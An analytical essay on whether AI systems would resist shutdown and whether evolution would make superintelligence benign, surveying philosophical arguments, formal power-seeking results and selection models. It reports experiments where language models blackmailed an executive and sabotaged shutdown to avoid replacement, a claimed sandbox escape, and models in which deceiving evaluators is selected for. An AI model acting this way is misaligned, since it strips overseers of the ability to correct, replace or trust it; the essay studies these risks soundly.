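The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that in principle an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine could be highly intelligent and have computing decimals of pi as its only final goal.

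Bostrom notes some minor limits to his orthogonality thesis. For example, a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis otherwise fits Turchin's claim that nobody can deduce a supreme goal from knowledge. It also means that a very intelligent machine need not develop a will to immortality.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, improving one's intelligence and technology, and acquiring resources. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that survival is on such lists because it is useful, not because life is desirable in itself. Bostrom limits the argument for self-preservation to agents whose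 goals extend some way into the future. He adds that designers could build a machine that places no final value on its own survival.

He considers keeping one's goals even more fundamental than survival. Software can move to another computer or copy itself, so an agent may care little about a particular machine as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Cybernetic immortality is almost the reverse, because Turchin wanted the creative person to continue even if that person's aims changed beyond recognition. The chess robot would let a completely different mind replace it if that mind won more chess games, but it would resist a change that left its memories intact and made it prefer draughts.

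Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but once it has abandoned the goal, neglecting those means is no longer a failure. A defender of Bostrom can answer that before its goal changes, the chess robot can foresee that the change will mean fewer wins, so preventing the change is a means to a goal it still has.

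### What the mathematics proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. In one small example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. It can settle in one place in the left room or in either of two in the right room, while shutdown is a single state.

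An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will look for the best place to settle. Suppose the four places, one of which is shutdown, have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards, only six give shutdown the highest. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does better to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a weaker version of this result, for at least half of the arrangements, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the figure to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In the video game Pac-Man, a living player can reach thousands of situations that a dead one can't, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death the best choice.

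Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can no longer influence it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of shutdown is 1/2. The power of a place in the right room is 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two places, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

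The theorem concerns agents that always act optimally in a finite world, and Turner and colleagues say it does not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so randomly chosen ones may not represent what people will build.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar result about survival without assuming that an agent collects rewards over time. A dead agent can no longer affect the world, and a living one can usually produce the same result by doing nothing, while also having other options. Survival therefore never makes the agent's prospects worse, and for many goals it makes them better. Tarsney admits that this argument is somewhat idealised. In the replacement example, if the agent does nothing but still keeps the better system from taking over, nobody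 pursues the goal, and the 95 points that replacement offered are lost. Survival keeps every option open only if the agent can still step aside for its successor.

Tarsney also shows that the options in many real choices cannot be ranked by power, because each closes off something that another leaves open. In those cases, knowing that power is useful does not help predict what an agent will do. Predictions improve when one option offers nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome is likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

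The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and provide more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival. A critic objected that instrumental convergence is about reaching a better position for later. Gallow replied that he had used single decisions only to introduce the idea, and had then extended his results to sequences of decisions. He and Tarsney disagree less than it seems, because if survival really keeps every option open and adds others, Gallow's bias towards having more choices also favours survival.

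### From useful to dangerous

Even if survival is useful for most goals, an agent might not do whatever it takes to survive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point about power in general. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. An argument that machines will endanger humanity has to show that they will want power enough to pursue it even if humanity permanently loses control.

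Thorstad also tests the theorem with a variation he calls Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states that an agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or sensible agents will treat all these states as much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible. If it is right, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do about ordinary shutdown.

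This is a good objection to counting but does little to weaken Omohundro's argument. However large Dreamland is, the chess robot stays out because nobody plays chess there. Omohundro reasons from the robot's goal, whereas Turner and colleagues ask what would happen if nobody knew the goal. Engineers mostly build machines to do jobs that a switched-off machine can't do, so survival may be useful to such machines more often than random goals would suggest.

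Engineers also choose their machines' other values. To illustrate the random rearrangement of an agent's values, Thorstad describes a man who would help an old lady across the street and is horrified by the thought of robbing her. Someone could swap these attitudes on paper, but the man was never likely to acquire the swapped ones. Thorstad thinks machines trained on a wide range of human knowledge will likewise be unlikely to end up with disastrous values. He asked the language model GPT-4o, in the role of a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused. But a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how it will act when it has tools and meets an obstacle to its task.

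In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. The argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous form of convergence. If promoting a goal means raising the probability of success, whether survival promotes it depends on the alternative. In the replacement example, survival raises the probability by 90 points compared with shutdown and no successor, but lowers it by 5 points compared with replacement.

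### Machines that never evolved

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a machine would not want to live, and that people who expect otherwise confuse two meanings of "goal". Evolution gave animals drives that persist from one situation to the next and belong to a self that resists destruction, while programmers give machines narrow targets tied to a particular task. Boudry writes that a language model will sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything.

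Boudry makes a similar distinction about deception. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for these patterns spread because birds leave the moth alone, so the genes have something at stake. In his view, a language model that produces a lie has no comparable stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether the lie succeeds.

In a companion essay for Human Progress, Boudry points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. But a chess program chooses only moves on a board, and it has no representation of its power supply or way to protect it. Omohundro's robot can consider any action that leads to more victories. The two machines differ in what they can predict and do, and neither needs an evolved instinct.

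Omohundro had already answered the objection that his argument applies only to evolved systems, replying that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. A company's lawyers may fight its liquidation because they have a contract to finish, without the company feeling any attachment to life. The argument does require that the system have a goal that extends past the moment of shutdown, understand that shutdown would prevent it from achieving that goal, be able to act on this understanding, and have no other goal that outweighs it. Natural selection is one way to produce such a system, and Boudry agrees that it might do so among machines that copied themselves in the wild. Training or instructions could also produce one.

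Boudry's stronger objection is that designers can avoid giving machines such goals. They can tell a machine to pursue a target only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that developers increasingly combine many specialised models that start up for a brief task and then stop. In such a system, it may be unclear what would be trying to survive.

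However, the wording of a time limit matters. Suppose a company scores a translation agent by the total pages it completes, at 10 pages an hour. Three more hours mean 30 more pages, so the agent has a reason to stay on even though it scores nothing while it is off. If the company scores it by pages per hour instead, stopping does not lower its score. But an agent that starts with an easy chapter at 12 pages an hour and expects a harder one next will score better if someone stops it early. Boudry is right that nobody has to build a machine that tries to keep running, but designers need to check what their scoring rewards.

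He also suggests reducing the machine's reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. This works if designers always detect resistance. Suppose an agent has earned 20 points when it is ordered to shut down and would have 90 if it carried on to the end. If its designers detect resistance 70 per cent of the time, resisting has an expected value of 0.3 × 90 = 27, which is more than the 20 it keeps by stopping. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, resisting is worth only 18, so the agent does better to stop.

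### Giving a machine bodily needs

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the robots could monitor their condition and act to maintain it. Living bodies do this through homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range the body needs to work. Man and Damasio thought that a machine that regulated itself this way might develop an equivalent of feelings, and that events could then matter to it.

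Turchin's imaginary water animal, which swims towards water at 16 degrees, has a need of this kind. It does not want to maximise its warmth or its lifespan. Boudry observes that evolution gives organisms many such immediate goals, and that animals don't have to explicitly want to spread their genes. On this account, the survival instinct that the project places at the top of an animal's hierarchy may be only the combined effect of hunger, thirst, fear and other needs.

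Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had earlier given homeostatic agents a simple mathematical form. In its simplest version, h is the current level of something the agent needs, h\* is the ideal level, and D is the distance between them. The reward for an action is the reduction in that distance:

r = D(before) − D(after), where D = |h − h\*|.

A robot whose ideal battery charge is 60 per cent earns 20 points by charging from 40 to 60 per cent. It can't collect points endlessly by draining and recharging the battery, because it loses 20 points when the charge falls back to 40. Over any period, its total reward is its initial distance from the ideal charge minus its final distance, so it can never earn more than the initial distance. In 2024, Roland Pihlakas and a colleague built simple test environments on a related principle, penalising agents for having too much of something they need as well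 as too little.

A machine that maximised its chance of survival would have no such stopping point. After reaching 99 per cent, it would aim for 99.9 per cent, which might mean more batteries, a spare body and guards. But a bounded need can lead to the same behaviour if the machine also tries to make certain that the need stays satisfied. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that aims to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them and acquire more resources for further checks, as long as no other action served its goal better.

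Even a small drawback to checking can end this. Suppose the paperclips are worth 100 points and the agent is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, the first adds 0.9 points, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If each check also loses the agent 0.01 points, it stops after two. Designers could also tell it to stop once it is 99 per cent sure. As with the island town that needed only enough safety, it matters whether the agent has to meet a standard or reach a maximum.

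The robot's designers also have to decide what shutdown means for its needs. The robot has a reason to resist shutdown if the formula treats being switched off as having an empty battery, but it loses nothing if the formula stops applying. Boudry would make the robot indifferent, since he thinks a machine should never object when authorised people turn it off. He rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must protect its own existence. Man and Damasio want a machine to care about its condition, so they would find it harder to make it indifferent to its end.

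Limiting how much the need is worth reduces this danger but does not remove it. In the replacement example, a bodily need worth up to 20 points has the same effect as valuing survival at 20, and the agent refuses to be replaced. If the need is worth no more than 4 points, continuing is worth at most 94, and the agent accepts replacement, which is worth 95. But if the replacement's chance of success were only 0.92, the same agent would refuse, because even a small need for self-maintenance makes the machine prefer itself to a slightly better successor.

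### Experiments with language models

The best-known tests put language models in invented situations that threatened them with replacement. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published results for sixteen models from several companies. Each model acted as an agent handling email for a fictional firm and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

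Boudry thinks the results show role-play. Models learned from human writing how people behave in corporate intrigues, and this story repeatedly hinted that blackmail was the next step. Sympathetic colleagues in the emails even treated the shutdown like a friend's execution. He concludes that the models continued a story and had no wish to survive, but he also warns against giving such unpredictable agents free access to email and bank accounts.

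One of Anthropic's findings is some evidence against this explanation. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If the model had only been playing a part in what it recognised as fiction, one might expect the opposite. But a model that suspects a test may behave better because it has learned what testers want, and its statements about what it believes may be unreliable. A model can also continue a story without stating that it is fiction.

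Anthropic also tried to separate the threat of replacement from conflicts over the agent's goal. In one version, researchers told the models to welcome replacement by an updated model. Most models then used blackmail less often, but the rates did not fall to zero. This version is close to the replacement example. An agent that valued survival only as a means should usually have accepted replacement, but a model that distrusted the new system, or imitated a frightened employee, would also have refused.

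Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler set-up in 2025. Models worked through simple mathematics problems and were warned that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. In later experiments with more models and other wordings, the rate reached 97 per cent in some cases. Models resisted more often when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake.

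Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the original instructions were ambiguous, because they told the models both to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown that would make this impossible. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 complied every time. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong final goal of survival, at least in that setting. It is equally consistent with a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work and one that misunderstood which instruction took priority. In Palisade's later tests, some models still disobeyed some explicit instructions, so ambiguity does not explain every case.

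The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* connects an attempted escape by o1, an older OpenAI model, with the theory of basic drives, which had predicted such behaviour. Anyone who expected a model to imitate the machines of science fiction would have predicted it too. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay cites a later case outside a scripted story. According to the reader, agents running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, left an isolated test environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and avoided detection over a weekend. The reader calls this "functional self-preservation". If the agents avoided detection to continue their task, survival was a means for them, but that did not make their conduct less dangerous.

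A more direct test would vary how good the replacement is. Suppose researchers convinced an agent that its successor had exactly the same goal and was certain to reach it. Continuing would then gain the agent 100(0.9 − 1) + s, or s − 10, so an agent that still refused to be replaced would have to value its own continuation at more than 10 points. This assumes that s is stable. In Palisade's experiment, one added instruction reduced o3's resistance from 79 runs in 100 to 7, which one would not expect if the model were strongly and constantly attached to its own survival.

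## Does evolution favour cooperation, and would it make superintelligence benign?

A machine that resists being switched off might still treat people well, just as most people who want to live are decent neighbours. Several writers close to the project think that evolution favours cooperation, and some of them hope this will also hold for minds far more capable than human ones. None of them sets out the whole argument in steps, but together their writings suggest one:

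1. Evolution has repeatedly joined competitors into larger, cooperating wholes.
2. It has done so because cooperation pays.
3. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at almost everything, will be a product of evolution or will at least understand it.
4. It will therefore cooperate with people.

Most of those who supply a premise stop before the conclusion.

### From cells to superintelligence

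John Stewart, who belonged to an evolution research group at Heylighen's university, argues that cooperation has grown. *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe* (Stewart, 2010) continues the case he made in his book *Evolution's Arrow* (2000). Like Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, he lists transitions from self-copying molecules through cells and bodies to societies. He expects the next step to be a global society whose government prevents war and international pollution, and later steps to link life from different planets.

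The journalist Robert Wright made a similar case about human history in *Nonzero* (2000). The title refers to games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Wright argued that technologies such as writing and money kept giving people new ways to benefit one another, and that societies grew larger as they used them. But he thought interdependence only made shared prosperity possible and did not guarantee it, since interdependent countries can also ruin one another.

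Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, counts artificial intelligence as a major evolutionary transition. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025), he compares it with the Industrial Revolution, when people and heat engines came to depend on each other. He credits Turchin with describing such transitions about two decades before Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did. He thinks nuclear war and climate change are far more pressing dangers than hostile machines. But he does not promise that people will benefit from the transition, and writes that nobody yet knows what competition or cooperation looks like "in a world full of AI actors in addition to humans".

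The futurist John Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, comes closest to concluding that evolution would make superintelligence benign. He believes that networks of minds become more ethical and empathic as they become more complex, and that life after biology will be more ethical than biological life could ever be. His evidence comes mainly from histories by Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, who argue that people have become less violent. Smart admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". Vidal, who founded a research community with Smart in 2008, is more guarded and warns that people can misuse evolutionary principles.

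The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev acted on a belief like Smart's. From 1999 he used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars without asking anyone's permission. He assumed that whoever could receive them would be more advanced and morally better than humans. The writer David Brin wanted an international debate before anyone sent more messages. Smart shares much of Zaitsev's hope but sided with Brin, which seems right because nobody can yet test Zaitsev's assumption.

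Pinker attributes much of the decline in violence to states that punish it. If he is right, people became more peaceful partly because states restrained them, so the decline gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to be peaceful if nobody can restrain it.

### Cheats, managers and parasites

Individuals often benefit from cooperating, but they can benefit more from cheating. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, Heylighen (1993) called the origin of cooperation a fundamental problem for evolutionary ethics. He thought that without a satisfactory explanation of how cooperative societies had emerged, nobody could say how they would develop.

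Heylighen borrows Donald Campbell's distinction between weak altruism, which benefits someone else more than the person who acts, and strong altruism, which benefits someone else at that person's expense. A fisherman who repairs a harbour wall, gaining 10 while his neighbours gain 50, is weakly altruistic. The woman who drowned going back for the minibus driver was strongly altruistic. The benefits of cooperation can explain the fisherman's work but not her rescue attempt. If people one day had nothing that a superintelligence needed, they would be relying on it to be strongly altruistic.

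Cooperation on something like a harbour wall is at risk from neighbours who leave the work to others, like a wolf that lets the rest of the pack hunt. Heylighen, Callebaut and Bernheim write in their research proposal *Evolutionary transitions* that such free riders eventually outcompete the cooperators and destroy the group from within, unless a control mechanism restrains them. Stewart calls this mechanism a manager. DNA manages the cells of a body, and governments manage societies. A manager punishes cheats, rewards contributors and keeps a share of the proceeds, so it does better when the whole group does better.

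Heylighen and colleagues suggest that a manager may begin as a parasite. For example, the bacteria that entered larger cells and became mitochondria now supply those cells with energy, and some dictatorships have gradually turned into tolerable governments. The researchers reason that a parasite that depends wholly on its host does best by keeping the host healthy, and that one living off a group also gains by getting the members to work together. They presented this as a hypothesis and planned to test it with a computer simulation.

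In the most promising version of the hopeful argument, a superintelligence might start by exploiting people and end up managing them, preventing wars and rewarding useful work because it lives off what they produce. Agüera y Arcas gives a reason to expect this. He writes that AI systems depend on people, wheat, cows and human culture even more than people do.

But this argument holds only if the parasite depends entirely on its host. Parasites that pass only from a host to its offspring tend to become milder, because they die out if the host doesn't reproduce. Parasites that can reach new hosts while killing the old one can remain deadly. Cholera bacteria, for example, spread through drinking water. Agüera y Arcas himself expects AI systems with robot bodies to take on an enormous range of physical work soon. Machines that could run their own power stations and chip factories could survive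 without keeping people healthy.

Principia Cybernetica's editors write that natural selection did produce altruism, but slowly, because variation is blind. They rely instead on moral codes, which can reach would-be cheats within a single lifetime. AI systems trained on human writing learn these codes too, but they also learn how people deceive and betray one another. Agüera y Arcas considers this unavoidable, because a system must be able to model jealous or controlling behaviour to understand people.

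### When retaliation stops working

A standard game called the prisoner's dilemma makes it possible to calculate when cooperation pays. In each round, two sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each side's points depend on both choices:

| | The other side cooperates | The other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting brings more points whatever the other side does. If the game may continue, however, each side can threaten to defect forever after the first betrayal. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A side that cooperates throughout with a cooperative partner can expect a total of

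3/(1 − d).

A side that defects gets 5 points once, and then P points in every later round, where P is what it still earns when its partner retaliates:

5 + dP/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

d ≥ 2/(5 − P).

With the points in the table, P is 1, so the chance of continuing has to be at least 0.5. This is modest, since a game with a 0.5 chance of continuing lasts only two rounds on average.

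Suppose now that one side is humanity and the other is a superintelligence. People can retaliate by withholding electricity, repairs and raw materials. The more of these the machines can provide for themselves, the less they lose:

| Points per round left to the stronger side after retaliation | Chance of continuing needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

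If the chance of another round is always 0.8, cooperation brings the stronger side 15 points on average. Betrayal brings it 9 points if retaliation leaves it with 1 point a round, but 16.2 if it still gets 2.8. Once it can earn 3 points a round without human help, it loses nothing by betraying people, however long the relationship might have lasted.

The real situation could be worse, because in the game both sides always come back for the next round. A superintelligence might use its first betrayal to make retaliation impossible. People also have to be willing to carry out their threat. Agüera y Arcas gives the example of a nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. In the United States today, it would stop water pumps, lorries and farms, and huge numbers of people would die. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, it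 would not have been a catastrophe. A society that relied on AI to run these things would suffer similar harm if it switched the AI off, so a threat to do so would not be very believable.

A high chance that the game will continue does not guarantee cooperation either. If each side expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, even if the game lasts a thousand rounds.

All of this assumes that the stronger side cares only about its own points. Suppose it also values each point people receive at a fraction w of one of its own. Cooperating with people who cooperate is then worth 3 + 3w, while betraying them is still worth 5, because they get nothing. If w is at least two-thirds, it will cooperate with them without any threat. The gains from cooperation do not create this concern for people, so it has to come from the stronger side's makers or from somewhere else.

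### Members and outsiders

A group whose members cooperate may still harm outsiders. The cells of a body cooperate in killing bacteria, and ants that would die for their own colony fight other colonies. Stewart attributes the growth of cooperation partly to larger cooperative organisations outcompeting others. This gives each group a reason to cooperate internally, but not with the groups it outcompetes.

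Human society is the most recent of the great cooperative wholes on most lists. Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of mammals. They also mention what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, which is that the gorilla's survival now depends on decisions made by humans, a close relative that is better at thinking. Many people wish gorillas well, and some pay to protect them, but gorillas are still endangered.

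Stewart points out that once a single global society exists, it will have no immediate rivals, so competition will no longer push it towards more cooperation. It will do whatever its members value. Likewise, a superintelligence without rivals would not lose out to a more generous competitor if it treated people badly, so whether it treated them well would depend on its goals.

Being part of a cooperative group is also not always good for its members. Cooperation between farmers, wheat and animals spread across the world while the lives of many participants got worse. Agüera y Arcas remarks that nobody considers battery chickens great winners just because farmers keep so many of them. He also cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argues that early farming damaged people's health and freedom even though it allowed far more of them to live.

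### Would understanding evolution help?

Even without an evolved tendency to cooperate, a superintelligence might learn from the history of life that it ought to. Stewart makes this kind of argument about intelligent organisms in general. He thinks that when they understand evolution, they will see that it will stall on their planet unless they deliberately carry it forward, and that doing so is the only way they can contribute to something that might last indefinitely. He concludes that such beings would not be hostile if they travelled into space, because they would know they needed other living things to achieve their goals.

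Stewart says that this reasoning does not commit the naturalistic fallacy, since it derives goals from deeper values as well as from facts. He assumes that intelligent organisms want life to flourish and their own lives to have meaning, so the argument works only for a mind that already has these values. Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to compute the decimals of pi could understand evolution perfectly and still keep that goal.

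It is also unclear what people could offer such a mind. Stewart expects civilisations to join forces to share knowledge and increase their power. Agüera y Arcas describes today's AI models as compressed versions of humanity's collective intelligence, so people may already have handed over much of the knowledge they could otherwise trade.

Stewart warns that people will build artificial intelligence to satisfy "stone age" desires, such as those for status, food and power, unless they first free themselves from the motives they inherited. He does not claim that it will be benign, since in his view a good outcome depends on a choice humanity has not yet made.

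Intelligence by itself does not seem to make people kind. *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), a fictional account of how humanity fails to control AI, gives the real example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited so many graduates of leading universities that people called it the religion for the elite. In 1995 its members released poison gas in the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. One cult does not disprove a general tendency for cleverer people to be kinder. But such a tendency would not be very reassuring if there will be only one superintelligence, or a few, because an exception could be disastrous.

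### Selection for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, draws the opposite conclusion from evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may come to dominate the development of AI and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants must inherit the differences. AI systems differ, companies copy the successful ones, and the copies keep many of the features that made the originals successful. New generations of AI systems could also follow one another within minutes, so selection could work much faster than in animals.

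Hendrycks imagines that one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options. It may seldom commit a crime, but it does better than its rival when a crime would be profitable and nobody would notice. Other companies then have to relax their own rules or lose business. Selfish machines can spread this way even if no programmer wants them, and a few developers who build altruistic ones cannot prevent it.

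Hendrycks acknowledges that evolution has also produced cooperation, for example among ants, but argues that AI development lacks the conditions for it. In Boudry and Friederich's summary of his argument, altruism evolves when it helps relatives or when others return the favour, and neither is likely between people and machines that surpass them in every way. The point about returning favours fits the repeated game, in which cooperation collapses once the weaker side has too little to offer or withhold.

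His conclusion also depends on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, uses the word for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers counts as selfish even if it does not believe it has done anything wrong. Markets may well select for selfishness in this sense, since it includes much ordinary automation. But tractors replaced millions of farm workers and had no tendency to resist human control, so it takes a further argument to show that machines that displace people will also pursue their own interests against them.

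### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Many breeds have evolved to be meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. The traits that evolve depend on who controls reproduction and what they want. Boudry and Friederich write that people have so far controlled the reproduction of AI systems, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

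A simple calculation shows how much this control matters. If agents told only not to get caught start with 1 per cent of the market and spread 10 per cent faster per generation than law-abiding agents, they make up 54 per cent after 50 generations. If customers and regulators detect and remove one in ten of them in every generation, their number instead changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per generation relative to the others, and their share falls to about 0.6 per cent after 50 generations. Breeders therefore do not have to catch every bad system, as long as they remove enough of them to outweigh their advantage in the market.

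Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. The comparison with dog breeding is also imperfect, because breeders work with small inherited variations, whereas engineers borrow ideas from rival systems and sometimes start from scratch. This makes AI development even less like natural selection, in which small differences build up within separate lineages.

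A clever system that understood its breeders were selecting against selfishness might deceive them by behaving well until it was free to do otherwise. Boudry and Friederich answer that only a system that was already selfish would have a motive to do this, so the deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without designers noticing and correcting the trend. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that, though they grant that deceptive machines could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

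Their case is weaker where competition makes the breeders careless. They compare AI with other risky technologies such as aviation, which has a good safety record overall. Wood's account of the Boeing 737 Max shows how competition can undermine that safety. Under pressure from its rival Airbus, Boeing rushed out the new design and skipped retraining for pilots, and the American regulator approved it despite safety concerns. Software that could force the nose down responded to faulty sensor readings, and 346 people died in two crashes less than five months apart. Regulators eventually selected against the dangerous design by grounding the aircraft worldwide, but an AI system that had spread copies of itself might not be so easy to recall.

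Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time, selection could favour those that best resisted removal. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Müller and his colleagues warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Viruses, for example, have no intelligence, yet after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

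Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest. But one of them is Szathmáry. He and Maynard Smith drew up the best-known list of evolution's cooperative transitions, and even he does not infer from it that evolving machines would be safe.

### Machines that design their successors

AI systems, unlike dogs and viruses, already help to design their own offspring. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what might happen if they did all of the design. Each program proposes successors, and people decide how much computing power each program gets, which is its fitness. People therefore control selection but not variation. Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, because a program may differ greatly from its parent and designs never return to an earlier state.

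If y(t) lists how much of each program there is in generation t, the next generation is

y(t + 1) = QF y(t).

F multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, and Q contains the probability that each program will design each possible successor.

Ronald Fisher proved that selection raises average fitness if there are no mutations. In Harris's model, fitness need not rise. For example, if every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, people can allocate computing power however they like, but they will have no better programs to choose from.

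An individual program's fitness also matters less in the long run than the success of its lineage, so a program that is good at its job but bad at designing successors will eventually lose out. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is ahead by 4 to 1.5. After four generations, B's line has overtaken it, and after ten, B's line is ahead by about 58 to 4. Harris measures a lineage's success by its average growth factor over many generations, much as Pence and Ramsey measure the fitness of organisms.

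Harris shows that average fitness does approach the highest reachable value if we also assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve a lineage's success even if its other descendants are worse.

He then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two qualities are independent, and programs pass them on separately. Under the same assumptions, evolution pushes both to their highest reachable values. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the best honest program has a fitness of 10 and the best deceptive one 13. If the two start in equal numbers and breed true, the deceptive program will be about 190 times as common as the honest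 one after 20 generations.

Harris's model bears on Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, because none of its programs needs a selfish motive. A program whose reports happen to make its work look better than it is gets more computing power, and so do successors that inherit the trait. But the model does not refute Boudry and Friederich, because it leaves out the countermeasures they expect designers to take. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough for deception to reduce fitness, selection would work against it.

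The model also omits communication, alliances and code borrowing among AI systems, so it cannot show whether they would cooperate with people or with one another. Harris calls it extremely simplified and draws only provisional conclusions. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. Even if almost every program were both fit and useful, a single disastrous one could outweigh the good the others did.

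### What evidence would decide between them

Much of this disagreement is about who will control copying and what will lead an AI system to be copied more. Researchers could investigate both, for example by looking for running AI systems that nobody decided to start and checking whether they persist, vary and pass on their differences. If such systems appeared but soon died out, that would support Boudry's view that AI is still domesticated. If they kept spreading and each generation was harder to remove, the danger that he and Hendrycks both describe would have begun.

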